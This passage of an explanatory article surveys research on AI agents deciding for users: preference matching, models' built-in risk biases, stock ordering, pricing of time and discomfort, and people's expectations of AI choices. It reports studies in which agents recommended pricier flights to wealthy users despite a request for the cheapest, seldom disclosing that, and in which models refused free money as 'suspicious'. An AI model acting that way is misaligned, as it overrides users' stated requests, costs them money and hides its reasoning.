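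For each additional effect a subject showed, the match rate was 4.1 percentage points lower for the prompt agent and 2.6 points lower for the examples agent. On those trends, the prompt agent would match about 77% of choices for a subject with no effects and 61% for a subject with all four. The examples agent's match rate would fall from 78% to 68%.

A subject who writes "I prefer the safer option" describes her first choice correctly but not her second. To cover both, she would have to explain how her caution changes with the probabilities, which few people could do in a sentence or two. Someone who follows expected utility only has to convey how much she values different amounts of money, but someone who doesn't must also convey how she weighs probabilities. Her past choices reflect both, whether or not she could explain them, but the agent has to work out a more complicated pattern from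 the same 13 examples.

Some of the decline may come from carelessness. A subject who chose at random would show two of the four effects on average, and no agent could predict her choices. But carelessness should hurt the examples agent at least as much as the prompt agent, because its examples are the careless choices. Carelessness explains the prompt agent's larger decline only if careless subjects also write especially poor prompts.

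*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness, found using simulated investors whose true preferences were known exactly. Each investor divided a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. Some investors were averse to disappointment, meaning they gave extra weight to the worse outcome. They gave the better outcome a weight of 1/(2 + β) instead of 1/2, where β measures the aversion. For even chances this is the same as Buchak's formula, and Kate's r(p) = p² corresponds to β = 2, a stronger aversion than any investor in the study had.

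In the study's latest version (April 2026), GPT-5 saw up to 125 past choices and recommended new ones. It learned ordinary risk aversion, where extra money matters less and less, better than disappointment aversion. Google's Gemini did best for investors with strong disappointment aversion, and Claude learned well across the widest range. GPT-5 was therefore weaker on the part of a person's attitude to risk that expected utility leaves out, and Ellis and Huang's subjects seem to have struggled to put that same part into words.

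### When instructions and past choices conflict

Subjects also chose which of their two agents would act for them in part of the experiment. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to match them better, which is not reliably above chance (p = 0.133). Although 82% picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the prompt agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their lottery choices were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated its lead.

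People who use an agent for months might learn from its mistakes, but these subjects had to decide before seeing any results. Still, a user's decision to rely on her instructions is weak evidence that they describe her well.

An agent could use both a person's past choices and a prompt, but it would need a rule for when the two conflict. The examples agent and the prompt agent disagreed on about a quarter of choices. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the past choices and the prompt, it followed the prompt in 67% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. They attribute this to training, because Anthropic's written principles give priority to a user's stated goals. This explanation is plausible but untested, and OpenAI's published rules also give priority to instructions in most cases.

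Claude gave the prompt too much weight if the only aim is to predict what the subject will do. Each pair has only two lotteries, so when two predictions conflict, one must be right. The examples agent finished about three points ahead overall, so it must have been right in about 57% of the conflicts. But a prompt is also a request, and a user who has gambled in the past and now writes "avoid big risks" may be trying to change her behaviour. An agent that followed her past choices instead would be overruling her.

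### Reading a match rate

People don't always repeat their own choices, so a match rate of 74% may leave less room for improvement than it seems to. *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a second round of the same questions about biases. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), models given the rest of a person's answers predicted the answers to those questions with 72% accuracy. This was 88% of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, so people were about 82% consistent on that measure. The questions differ from Ellis and Huang's lotteries, so the figure is only a rough guide to how high a match rate could go.

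Match rates also count every mismatch equally, although choosing the wrong lottery from a nearly equal pair hurts the subject little, while missing a much better one may hurt her a lot. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated how much utility each simulated investor would lose by following the model's advice. That calculation requires the investor's true utilities, which nobody knows for a real person.

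More importantly, the match rate only compares the agent's choice with the subject's. Some of the easy pairs contained a lottery that was worse by any reasonable standard. If a subject picked it because she misread a number, an agent that repeated her mistake scored a success and one that avoided it scored a failure. The same is true of an Allais-type choice that she would have revised after someone pointed out the conflict, as many people did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. A high match rate is evidence that the agent mirrors the subject well, but finding out whether she would have endorsed the copied choice would require showing it to her and asking.

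### Do models expect people to be too rational?

An agent with little information about its user must rely on assumptions about people in general, and in 2024 those assumptions were poor. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict human choices in nearly 10,000 problems, each a choice between two gambles. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while the predictions OpenAI's GPT-4o made by reasoning step by step had a correlation of 0.94. When GPT-4o predicted monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

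People make a similar assumption about each other. When people and GPT-4o inferred what someone liked from his choices, their inferences correlated at 0.97. This assumption could lead Kate's agent to take her caution as a sign that she likes the fashionable restaurant less than she does.

Later tests mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on risky choices. The leading models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, almost maximised expected payoff. Conversational models were much less rational but only slightly more like people, and no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. The conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options, which affected people much less. A developer therefore can't get a humanlike agent just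 by using a less rational model. The researchers used only three basic pairs of gambles, selected to show how people depart from maximising expected payoff, so the exact correlations may not hold for other choices.

Those models were making their own choices, but a mirroring agent has to answer as a particular person. Researchers call a model set up to do this a digital twin. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether twins built from the Twin-2K-500 answers reproduced 16 effects that the human sample had shown. Five of the six models reproduced between five and seven. The newest DeepSeek model tested, V4-Flash, reproduced 11, so the excess of rationality may be shrinking in some models. But in a task where the best strategy is always to bet on the more frequent outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of people. In a scenario about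 a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but in five of the models only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did.

The same assumption can cost a model money when it plays against people. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are*, a statement from HSE University in Russia, reports that models often lost guessing games because they played "too smart" for their human opponents.

### Fitting an agent to one person's biases

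Giving an agent more information about its user helps less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues built AI twins of people from their answers to over 500 questions and tested the twins in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model with no personal information scored 0.734. The full twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between their answers and the people's real answers was only 0.20. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't raise the best result much.

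Claude benefited more from 13 lottery choices than these twins did from 500 answers, probably because the lotteries resembled the decisions it had to predict. Zhang and Ma found something similar with personality questions. Twins given only the most relevant answers did nearly as well as those given everything. For an agent that books restaurants, a few of Kate's past restaurant choices would probably be more useful than a detailed account of her life.

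Researchers have also tried to give agents specific biases. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave each of 1,000 agents 21 traits measured in a real person, such as altruism, patience and aversion to risk. The agents then played a game in which one player offers a split of 100 coins and the other can accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Models without the traits accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. Adding the traits made them reject more low offers and reduced the gap between GPT-4o's responses and human ones by about two-thirds. But the traits and the human responses came from different groups of people, so the study shows that a group of agents can resemble a group of people and doesn't test whether any agent copied the person whose traits it was given.

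*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) has a related limitation. Its agents received profiles of ten types of traveller, chose routes that fit them, and showed some typical human biases under risk. Since the profiles included attitudes to risk, the study mainly tests whether a model can act out a description of the kind Ellis and Huang's subjects had trouble writing.

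Developers can avoid written descriptions by training the agent on choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) proposes surveying the user, fitting a utility function to the answers, and using that function to generate example choices for prompting or training a model. A developer can then produce thousands of examples from a short survey. But the agent learns to copy the function, so it will lack any of the user's habits that the function leaves out.

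Calibrating the strength of a bias is also difficult. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted a small reasoning model to act as if it felt mild fear. Fear makes people more cautious, but the model stopped gambling altogether, however good the odds. Directly changing the model's internal activations produced more graded and humanlike shifts, but less reliably. An agent told that its user is "a bit nervous about money" might therefore refuse every investment.

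An agent may also show the same bias as a person but for different reasons, and so choose differently from the person when circumstances change. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models on choices between standard and premium products. People who think of a purchase as a treat tend to care more about quality and less about price, so they buy the premium version more often. The models also chose it more often when the prompt included a cue that the purchase was a treat. But they became both more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A shopping agent might therefore correctly buy its user expensive jam for a birthday breakfast, but misjudge whether she would still want it if the price rose.

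## Purchases and stock orders: the biases language models bring themselves

In tests, language models without special instructions have shown biases of their own, including some that people share and some that hardly anyone has, and these affect what an agent buys. A developer therefore can't assume that the model starts out rational and decide only how many of the user's biases to add.

### Where the biases come from

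Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. The text includes statistics textbooks, but also people's explanations of why they took the sure thing, or why they flew business class once they could afford it. A model that predicts such text well has learned what people typically choose. Developers then adjust the model, often by having people rate its answers and training it to give the kind they rate highly. If raters like answers that sound prudent, the model learns to be prudent, whatever its eventual user thinks about risk.

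This second stage can remove biases as well as add them. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one study in which human-like errors faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and another in which training models to follow instructions gave them new biases. Either way, the text and the ratings come from people the principal has never met, so she has no particular reason to expect the model's habits to match her own.

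### Human-like preferences and rational beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked each of 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times per question. The latest draft is from January 2026, but the models date from 2022 to 2024. They counted an answer as rational if it was consistent with expected utility theory and the rules of probability, and as human-like if it was the irrational answer most people give.

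Six questions concerned preferences. In one, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second, it has received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure amount in both questions.

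The other ten questions were about beliefs. Some tested whether the model rates tails as more likely after a run of heads, or whether it treats a small sample as no less reliable than a large one.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
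| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than their predecessors to answer a preference question rationally, but 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, they were 33 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally and 24 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that human ratings made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power helped them find the correct statistical answers.

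Accurate beliefs and human preferences don't make these models ideal agents, because the preferences are those of the majority in old experiments, and many principals don't share them. The models may also have done well on beliefs partly because the questions are famous and the answers could have been in their training data. In a less familiar task, models forecast the next values of a fluctuating quantity from a chart. The large models were nearly unbiased one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated how long recent movements would last, as people do.

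To make language models answer more rationally, Bini and colleagues added one sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Across the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Asking the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

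On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the one-sentence instruction did not improve the answers. Adding a summary of well-known human biases, with a warning to avoid them, reduced rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Describing biases may also make a text predictor more likely to reproduce them.

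### Newer models and unfamiliar biases

The trend towards human-like preferences doesn't seem to have lasted. Kraishan's October 2026 test covered seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3. It used 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number or a description of losses instead of gains.

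Of the six biases, only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as people. All seven models shifted their estimates towards an irrelevant number, by about 1.6 points on average on a scale with 11 options. The wording of gains and losses also changed the models' choices, by about 3.4 points, but in the opposite direction from people's. An agent with this second bias would make the opposite mistake from a typical user, so it would neither decide as she does nor correct her error.

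On average, the models' choices also went against loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Kraishan notes that an agent maximising expected value would have produced the same result on these choices, so it may not be an error. With only five scenarios for each bias, the average was also too uncertain to establish the effect.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about equally biased whether it reasoned for several hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process) or not at all. An instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction could be due to chance. None of the models reasoned at great length, so the results may not apply to an agent that works on a purchase for an hour.

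Some biases depend on how options are presented. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, choose between investment portfolios. The models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk, and their rankings were nearly always transitive. But when two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. These effects matter mainly when options are close in value, as they often are in a list of flights.

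All 12 models were risk averse, though to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each one by a number β in the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Take a portfolio with a return of 6% and a deviation of 15%, and another with 12% and 40%. Qwen values them at 5.2 and 6.6 and so leans towards the risky one. Ministral values them at 3.0 and −7.9 and leans strongly towards the safe one. A saver who switched providers could end up with a very different pension without ever having mentioned risk.

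These models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. That may be why they look more cautious than the newest models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, which often calculated an expected value and acted on it.

Shopping agents can also react too strongly to relevant information, such as customer ratings, which are often a poor guide to quality. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports over 80,000 simulated purchases by 17 models. Ratings, prices and persuasive messages affected the models' choices far more than people's. Even GPT-4o Mini, one of the less sensitive models, became about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a product with better ratings, more than four times the human effect.

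According to MIT Media Lab's summary of these experiments, agents treated a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as hard rules. The connecting flight in the first section could be an example, if the agent gave "keep the price down" far more weight than the traveller did.

### How much stock to order

A shopkeeper who lets an agent order her stock faces what economists call the newsvendor problem. A seller decides in the morning how many newspapers to buy for the day. Unsold copies are worthless in the evening, and running out means losing sales. She should keep adding copies as long as the price, multiplied by the chance of selling the next copy, exceeds what that copy costs. With price p and unit cost c, the best order q* satisfies

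P(demand ≤ q*) = (p − c)/p.

Suppose the item sells for 12 francs and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If each unit costs 3 francs, the right side is 9/12, or 0.75, so she should order 225. The 226th unit would sell a quarter of the time and bring in 3 francs on average, exactly its cost. If each unit costs 9 francs, the right side is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

When people have to order stock before they know demand, which averages about 150 in this problem, they tend to order too close to that average. This is too little when margins are high and too much when they are low. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B for 15 rounds at a time, with feedback after each round, and compared their orders with those of people in an experiment published in 2000.

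| Average order | Unit cost 3 (best: 225) | Unit cost 9 (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

At the higher cost, GPT-4 ordered 100 units too many and people ordered 59 too many, so its error was 70% larger. This figure, the study's most striking, comes from only one model in one condition. At the lower cost, GPT-4 came slightly closer to the best order than people did. Its main weakness was barely reacting to the cost. When the unit cost tripled, GPT-4 cut its orders by only 7 units, while people cut theirs by 43.

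GPT-4's extra error is expensive. At a unit cost of 9, ordering 75 earns an average of about 114 francs a round. Ordering 134, as people did, earns about 46, and ordering 175, as GPT-4 did, loses about 84. A shopkeeper who delegated these orders to GPT-4 to avoid her own bias would have lost money instead of making a modest profit.

The models also chased demand, moving their next order towards what customers had just bought. Each round's demand was drawn independently from a known range, so the last round's demand did not help predict the next. After the largest gaps between order and demand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o adjusted towards the latest demand in 83–100% of cases, compared with 17–38% for people. In one round, GPT-4o ordered 230 units after high demand, although the best order was 75. Its stated reason was that it was balancing profit against inventory risk.

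Liu and colleagues then put the formula in the prompt. GPT-4o followed it almost perfectly. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right order and then adjusted it anyway, and in one condition its errors grew from round to round. Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' architecture and to GPT-4 "overthinking", but a comparison of three models that differ in many ways can't establish the cause.

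These are old models, and a current agent could solve the problem with one line of code. The experiment is still relevant to how developers set up an agent, because GPT-4 made errors with the formula partly by second-guessing a correct result. It is safer to calculate the order in ordinary software and require the agent to give a reason before it changes the quantity.

### What an hour of someone's time is worth

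A formula can give the best stock order, but many everyday purchases depend on a value that only the user can supply, such as how much money would make up for an extra hour in a waiting room. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to make such decisions while acting as a user's assistant. They varied the payment and looked for the amount at which a model accepted half the time. The pain in the last column is a harmless electric shock at half of the user's tolerance.

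| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

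The highest price for an hour's wait is 55 times the lowest. The models also differ in which discomfort they price higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price for an hour of hunger was eleven times its price for the shock, while GPT-4o's price for the shock was six times its price for the hunger.

Small changes in wording also changed the prices. When the request came from the user in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama accepted about €1 in English but refused even €1,000 in Chinese. Most of the models also turned down free money in at least one scenario. One reply described an offer of payment for no wait as suspicious. That suspicion would be reasonable towards a stranger's email, but nothing in the scenario suggested fraud, and the refusal cost the user money.

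Cedro and colleagues didn't measure what people would charge, so the table can't show which model is closest to a typical user. The prompts also contained nothing about the user's income or habits. Without such information, the agent can't follow the user's preferences or correct their mistakes, so it has to set its own price. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may answer more consistently, but a consistent price can still be wrong for a particular person.

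### Dearer flights for wealthier users

An agent that can read someone's email can estimate what her time is worth, which might solve this problem, but *Et Tu, Brute?*, from September 2026, found that agents also use personal information in ways the user hasn't asked for. In about 325,000 trials, agents based on 13 models recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 invented users. All the users were called Alex and made the same set of requests, but they differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The agent could choose whether to look up these facts before recommending five of 200 options.

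Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable results. These are the average differences for some of the models when the agent had access to the full profile:

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
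| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

More capable models weren't safer. GPT-5-nano often looked up the user's finances but hardly used the information. Most of the gap between wealthy and poor users came from recommending more expensive fares to the wealthy. Access to profiles and emails raised the average recommended fare by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones, compared with the fares recommended by an agent that knew nothing about the user.

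If the request is simply "find me a flight", this may be good service, since someone with plenty of money may well prefer a more comfortable seat. The experiment can't settle this because it measured prices, not satisfaction. But an agent that reasons this way is copying what it expects rich people to buy, so its choice won't reflect the preferences of a wealthy person who is careful with money.

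The defence fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Each agent listed five flights, so a user who read the whole list might still have spotted a cheaper one, but she would lose that chance if the agent bought the ticket itself.

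A numerical limit worked better than the word "cheapest". With a cap of $200, the difference nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Et Tu, Brute?* suggests that a model may read "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. A limit of "under $200" leaves much less room for such interpretation.

Whether hiding data helped depended on which data was hidden. Blocking the financial part of the profile brought the flight differences down to between −$11 and $17, but blocking the employment part increased GPT-5.5's insurance difference by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. Partial access to email could lead to larger differences than full access. Claude Opus 4.8's flight difference was $248 after it opened two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox, probably because agents tended to open the financial emails first and the other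 emails diluted their effect.

The experiment used artificial users and inboxes, with an extreme contrast between rich and poor, so the differences may be smaller in real life. A user can run a version of it herself by giving her agent the same request a few times, with and without access to her data, and asking it to justify any increase in price.

### Correcting someone with a biased agent

An agent should correct a person only if it makes smaller mistakes than she does at the task. General ability is a poor guide to this. GPT-4 answered most of the belief questions correctly but would have ordered stock less well than an ordinary person when margins were low. Developers of such an agent therefore have to test it on the decisions it will make, compare it with the people it will make them for, and repeat the test when the model changes.

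The agent can rely on software instead of its own judgement when a calculation or a record settles the matter, as with the stock order. It has no such check on preferences. If it judges that its user is too cautious or pays too much for comfort, the disagreement may only reflect what raters liked or how someone worded the prompt. The same doubt applies to an agent that serves a person's interests, and there the model's political leanings can also influence its judgement.

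Mirroring the user doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent that has seen a few of her choices still has to fill in the rest with its own defaults. Typical human biases don't make a model a better mirror, since the user's own biases may be different. Defaults also have a wider effect when many people share a model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points to early evidence that agents buy a narrower range of products than people do, and that an update to a model can shift market shares substantially. When a million shopkeepers each misjudge demand in their own way, some of the errors cancel out, but the errors are more likely to add up if they all use the same agent.

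Developers can replace some defaults directly. Buchanan and Foster trained the small model Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one cautious, and its choices matched both targets closely. Training fixes the attitude more firmly than telling the model to be a rational investor, but someone still has to choose the target. If the user can supply it, a few numbers are often enough. For example, a traveller can tell her agent that an hour of her time is worth $40 and that the fare must stay under $450, so the model doesn't have to guess either number.

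## Guessing games and unfair offers: what people expect an AI to choose

An agent that knows exactly what its user's time is worth can still surprise her if she expected it to choose differently. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how well people predict what an AI would choose for someone. Their subjects wrongly expected the AI to choose much as people in general do, and each also wrongly expected it to choose much as they would themselves.

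### Predicting an AI's choices

In January 2025, 300 US adults made nine decisions about bets, waiting for money, sharing it with strangers and playing simple games. They earned tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average in the same nine problems and a new one. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though the subjects didn't know that. They could read the researchers' instructions to the chatbot, which were to decide for a busy user. Each prediction within 10% of the right answer earned ten cents.

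| Problem | Subjects' own average | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
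| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.

GPT-4o was more patient than the subjects, more generous to strangers and much less cooperative in the game. It was also more sensitive to the odds. It bet less than people on the first bet, where a token returns 1.05 tokens on average, and more on the second, where a token returns 1.25. The subjects anticipated little of this. He and colleagues scored the average prediction on each of the nine problems from 0, if it equalled the average human choice, to 1, if it equalled the AI's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

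Subjects' predictions also followed their own choices. For every extra token out of 100 that a subject gave the stranger, she predicted that the AI would give about 0.35 tokens more. The link was positive in all nine problems. Everyone was predicting the same AI average, so better information can't explain it. Subjects weren't just repeating remembered answers either, because the link also appeared in a new problem about sharing 200 tokens. Those who had given more in the earlier sharing problems again predicted more generosity, while their bets explained little.

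People make the second mistake about each other too. When 300 new subjects predicted other people's choices, their predictions depended on their own choices about as strongly. But their average predictions were much more accurate. On average, they predicted that others would give away 24 tokens out of 100, and people actually gave away 20.

Subjects who used AI at least two days a week, or paid for a subscription, relied on their own choices to predict the AI's about as much as the rest did. The gap between GPT-4o's choices and the average person's is less likely to last than this tendency, since GPT-4o is an old model and had to answer without reasoning first. Subjects' predictions were already closer to the choices of two smaller models than to GPT-4o's.

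### How wrong predictions distort delegation

He and colleagues use a simple model to work out what these mistakes do to a user who must decide whether to delegate. Let b be the typical distance between the AI's choice and the average person's ideal choice, and t the distance between this user's ideal and the average person's. A choice costs her the square of its distance from her own ideal. If the AI's departures from the average person cancel out across problems, delegating costs her on average

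actual cost = b² + t²

She expects something smaller. She anticipates only a share k of the AI's departure from the average person, and she assumes that it shares a fraction s of her own departure:

expected cost = (kb)² + ((1 − s)t)²

A user with correct beliefs has k = 1 and s = 0. The experiment suggests values of roughly 0.15 and 0.4.

Suppose b is 4 and t is 5. Delegating costs 16 + 25 = 41, but she expects it to cost 0.36 + 9, or about 9.4. Suppose also that studying the decision herself would cost 20 in time and effort, and making her usual choice without studying it would cost 30. She should study it, but she delegates because she expects that to cost least.

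If people expect an AI to choose like the average person, improving the AI can make them worse off. Suppose a user with average tastes and k = 0.5 is too busy to study the decision, and her usual choice gives her a loss of 9. If b is 7, she expects a loss of 12.25 from delegating, so she sticks with her usual choice. If the developer then improves the AI until b is 5, she expects a loss of 6.25 and delegates, but her actual loss is 25 instead of 9.

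When people expect an AI to choose as they would, those with unusual tastes can do better than those closer to the average. Suppose the AI suits the average person perfectly, s is 0.4 and the usual choice again leads to a loss of 9. A user with t = 4 expects to lose 5.8 by delegating, so she delegates, but she loses 16. A user with t = 6 expects to lose 13 by delegating, so she keeps her usual choice and loses 9.

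The experiment measured people's predictions, not whether they delegated, so the finding of excessive delegation comes only from the model. The model also leaves out learning. A user might soon stop expecting her agent to choose as she would, at least if she can see its choices and not only the outcomes.

### A guessing game against machines

When researchers ask about AI in general, people describe it as rational. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated how a typical person or a typical AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 8.35 for the AI and 4.33 for the person. People also expect machines to be more likely than humans to sacrifice one person to save many.

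If people believe that AI is rational, this should affect how they play against it, and the p-beauty contest can test whether it does. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a fraction p of the average, often two-thirds. Suppose three players pick 50, 33 and 22. The average is 35 and the target is 23.3, so 22 wins. The player who picked 33 may have expected the others to average 50, and the winner may have expected the others to reason that way and pick 33, and so chosen two-thirds of 33.

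The reasoning can continue down to 0. The target can't exceed 67, so nobody should guess higher than that. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44, and so on. If everyone picks 0, nobody gains by changing their guess, which makes it the game's Nash equilibrium. But whether 0 is a good guess depends on what the other players guess. If one player guesses 0 and the other two guess 50 and 20, the target is 15.6 and 20 wins.

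Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the three-player game for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models. Half the students lowered their guesses and 38% raised them, and the decreases were much larger than the increases. The share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

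Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six said a model could reason its way to 0 or would know the game. Four expected cooperation, since the players split the prize if they all pick the same number. The other student expected the two models to cooperate at least with each other. The one-sixth of students who had shown the best strategic reasoning in other tasks accounted for more than a third of the zeros.

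In fact both 2023-era models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, picked 50, which would be the target only if the average were 75. The students' mistake didn't hurt their chances of winning, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both pick 50. In the other experiment, GPT-4o's average guess was 24, much closer to the students' own guesses.

A weakness of this result is that everyone played against people first and may have learned from the practice. Excluding the session that began with the three-player game against people shrinks the difference from 6 points to 4.1, and it is no longer statistically reliable. The rise in zeros is somewhat more robust.

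### Ten cents out of a dollar

Kitadai and colleagues' agents played the ultimatum game, in which both players get nothing if the responder rejects the proposed split. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, but many people reject offers they consider unfair.

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* reports a single round of this game with 626 people. Each learned that the other player, either a person or a recently developed AI, proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give them 10. The offer was accepted by 49.2% of those who received it from the AI and 37.5% of those who received it from a person. Participants who thought the proposer relied more on reason were more likely to accept, which fits the idea that people become more rational when they face a rational opponent. But participants rated the proposer after deciding, so some may have adjusted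 their ratings to match their decisions.

Accepting an unfair offer is rational only for someone who wants nothing but money. A person who would give up 10 cents to stop a greedy stranger from keeping 90 is also following her preferences consistently. She may accept the same offer from a machine because there is nobody to punish, in which case her goal is different but she isn't reasoning any better.

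People also seem less convinced that an AI acts on reason when they are judging a particular offer. On a scale from −8 (pure reason) to 8 (pure feeling), people in a separate survey rated a typical AI −5.8 on average, while the AI that had offered 10 cents received an average rating of −1.3. The questions differed, so this comparison is rough.

Other ultimatum experiments have produced conflicting results on how people respond to unfair offers from machines. *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* used 21 rounds and found that people were more likely to reject a bad offer from an AI than from a person. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that players generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used longer bargaining games and found that people accepted unfair AI offers more readily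 when another participant might receive the AI's earnings. The number of rounds may explain part of the conflict, because rejecting an offer can teach an opponent something only if more rounds follow. It is too early to say that people generally tolerate more unfairness from machines.

### Which splits people consider appropriate

The machine's winnings in these games often went to nobody, whereas a delegated agent divides money for its principal. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate when a language model stands in for a person. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought others would approve of.

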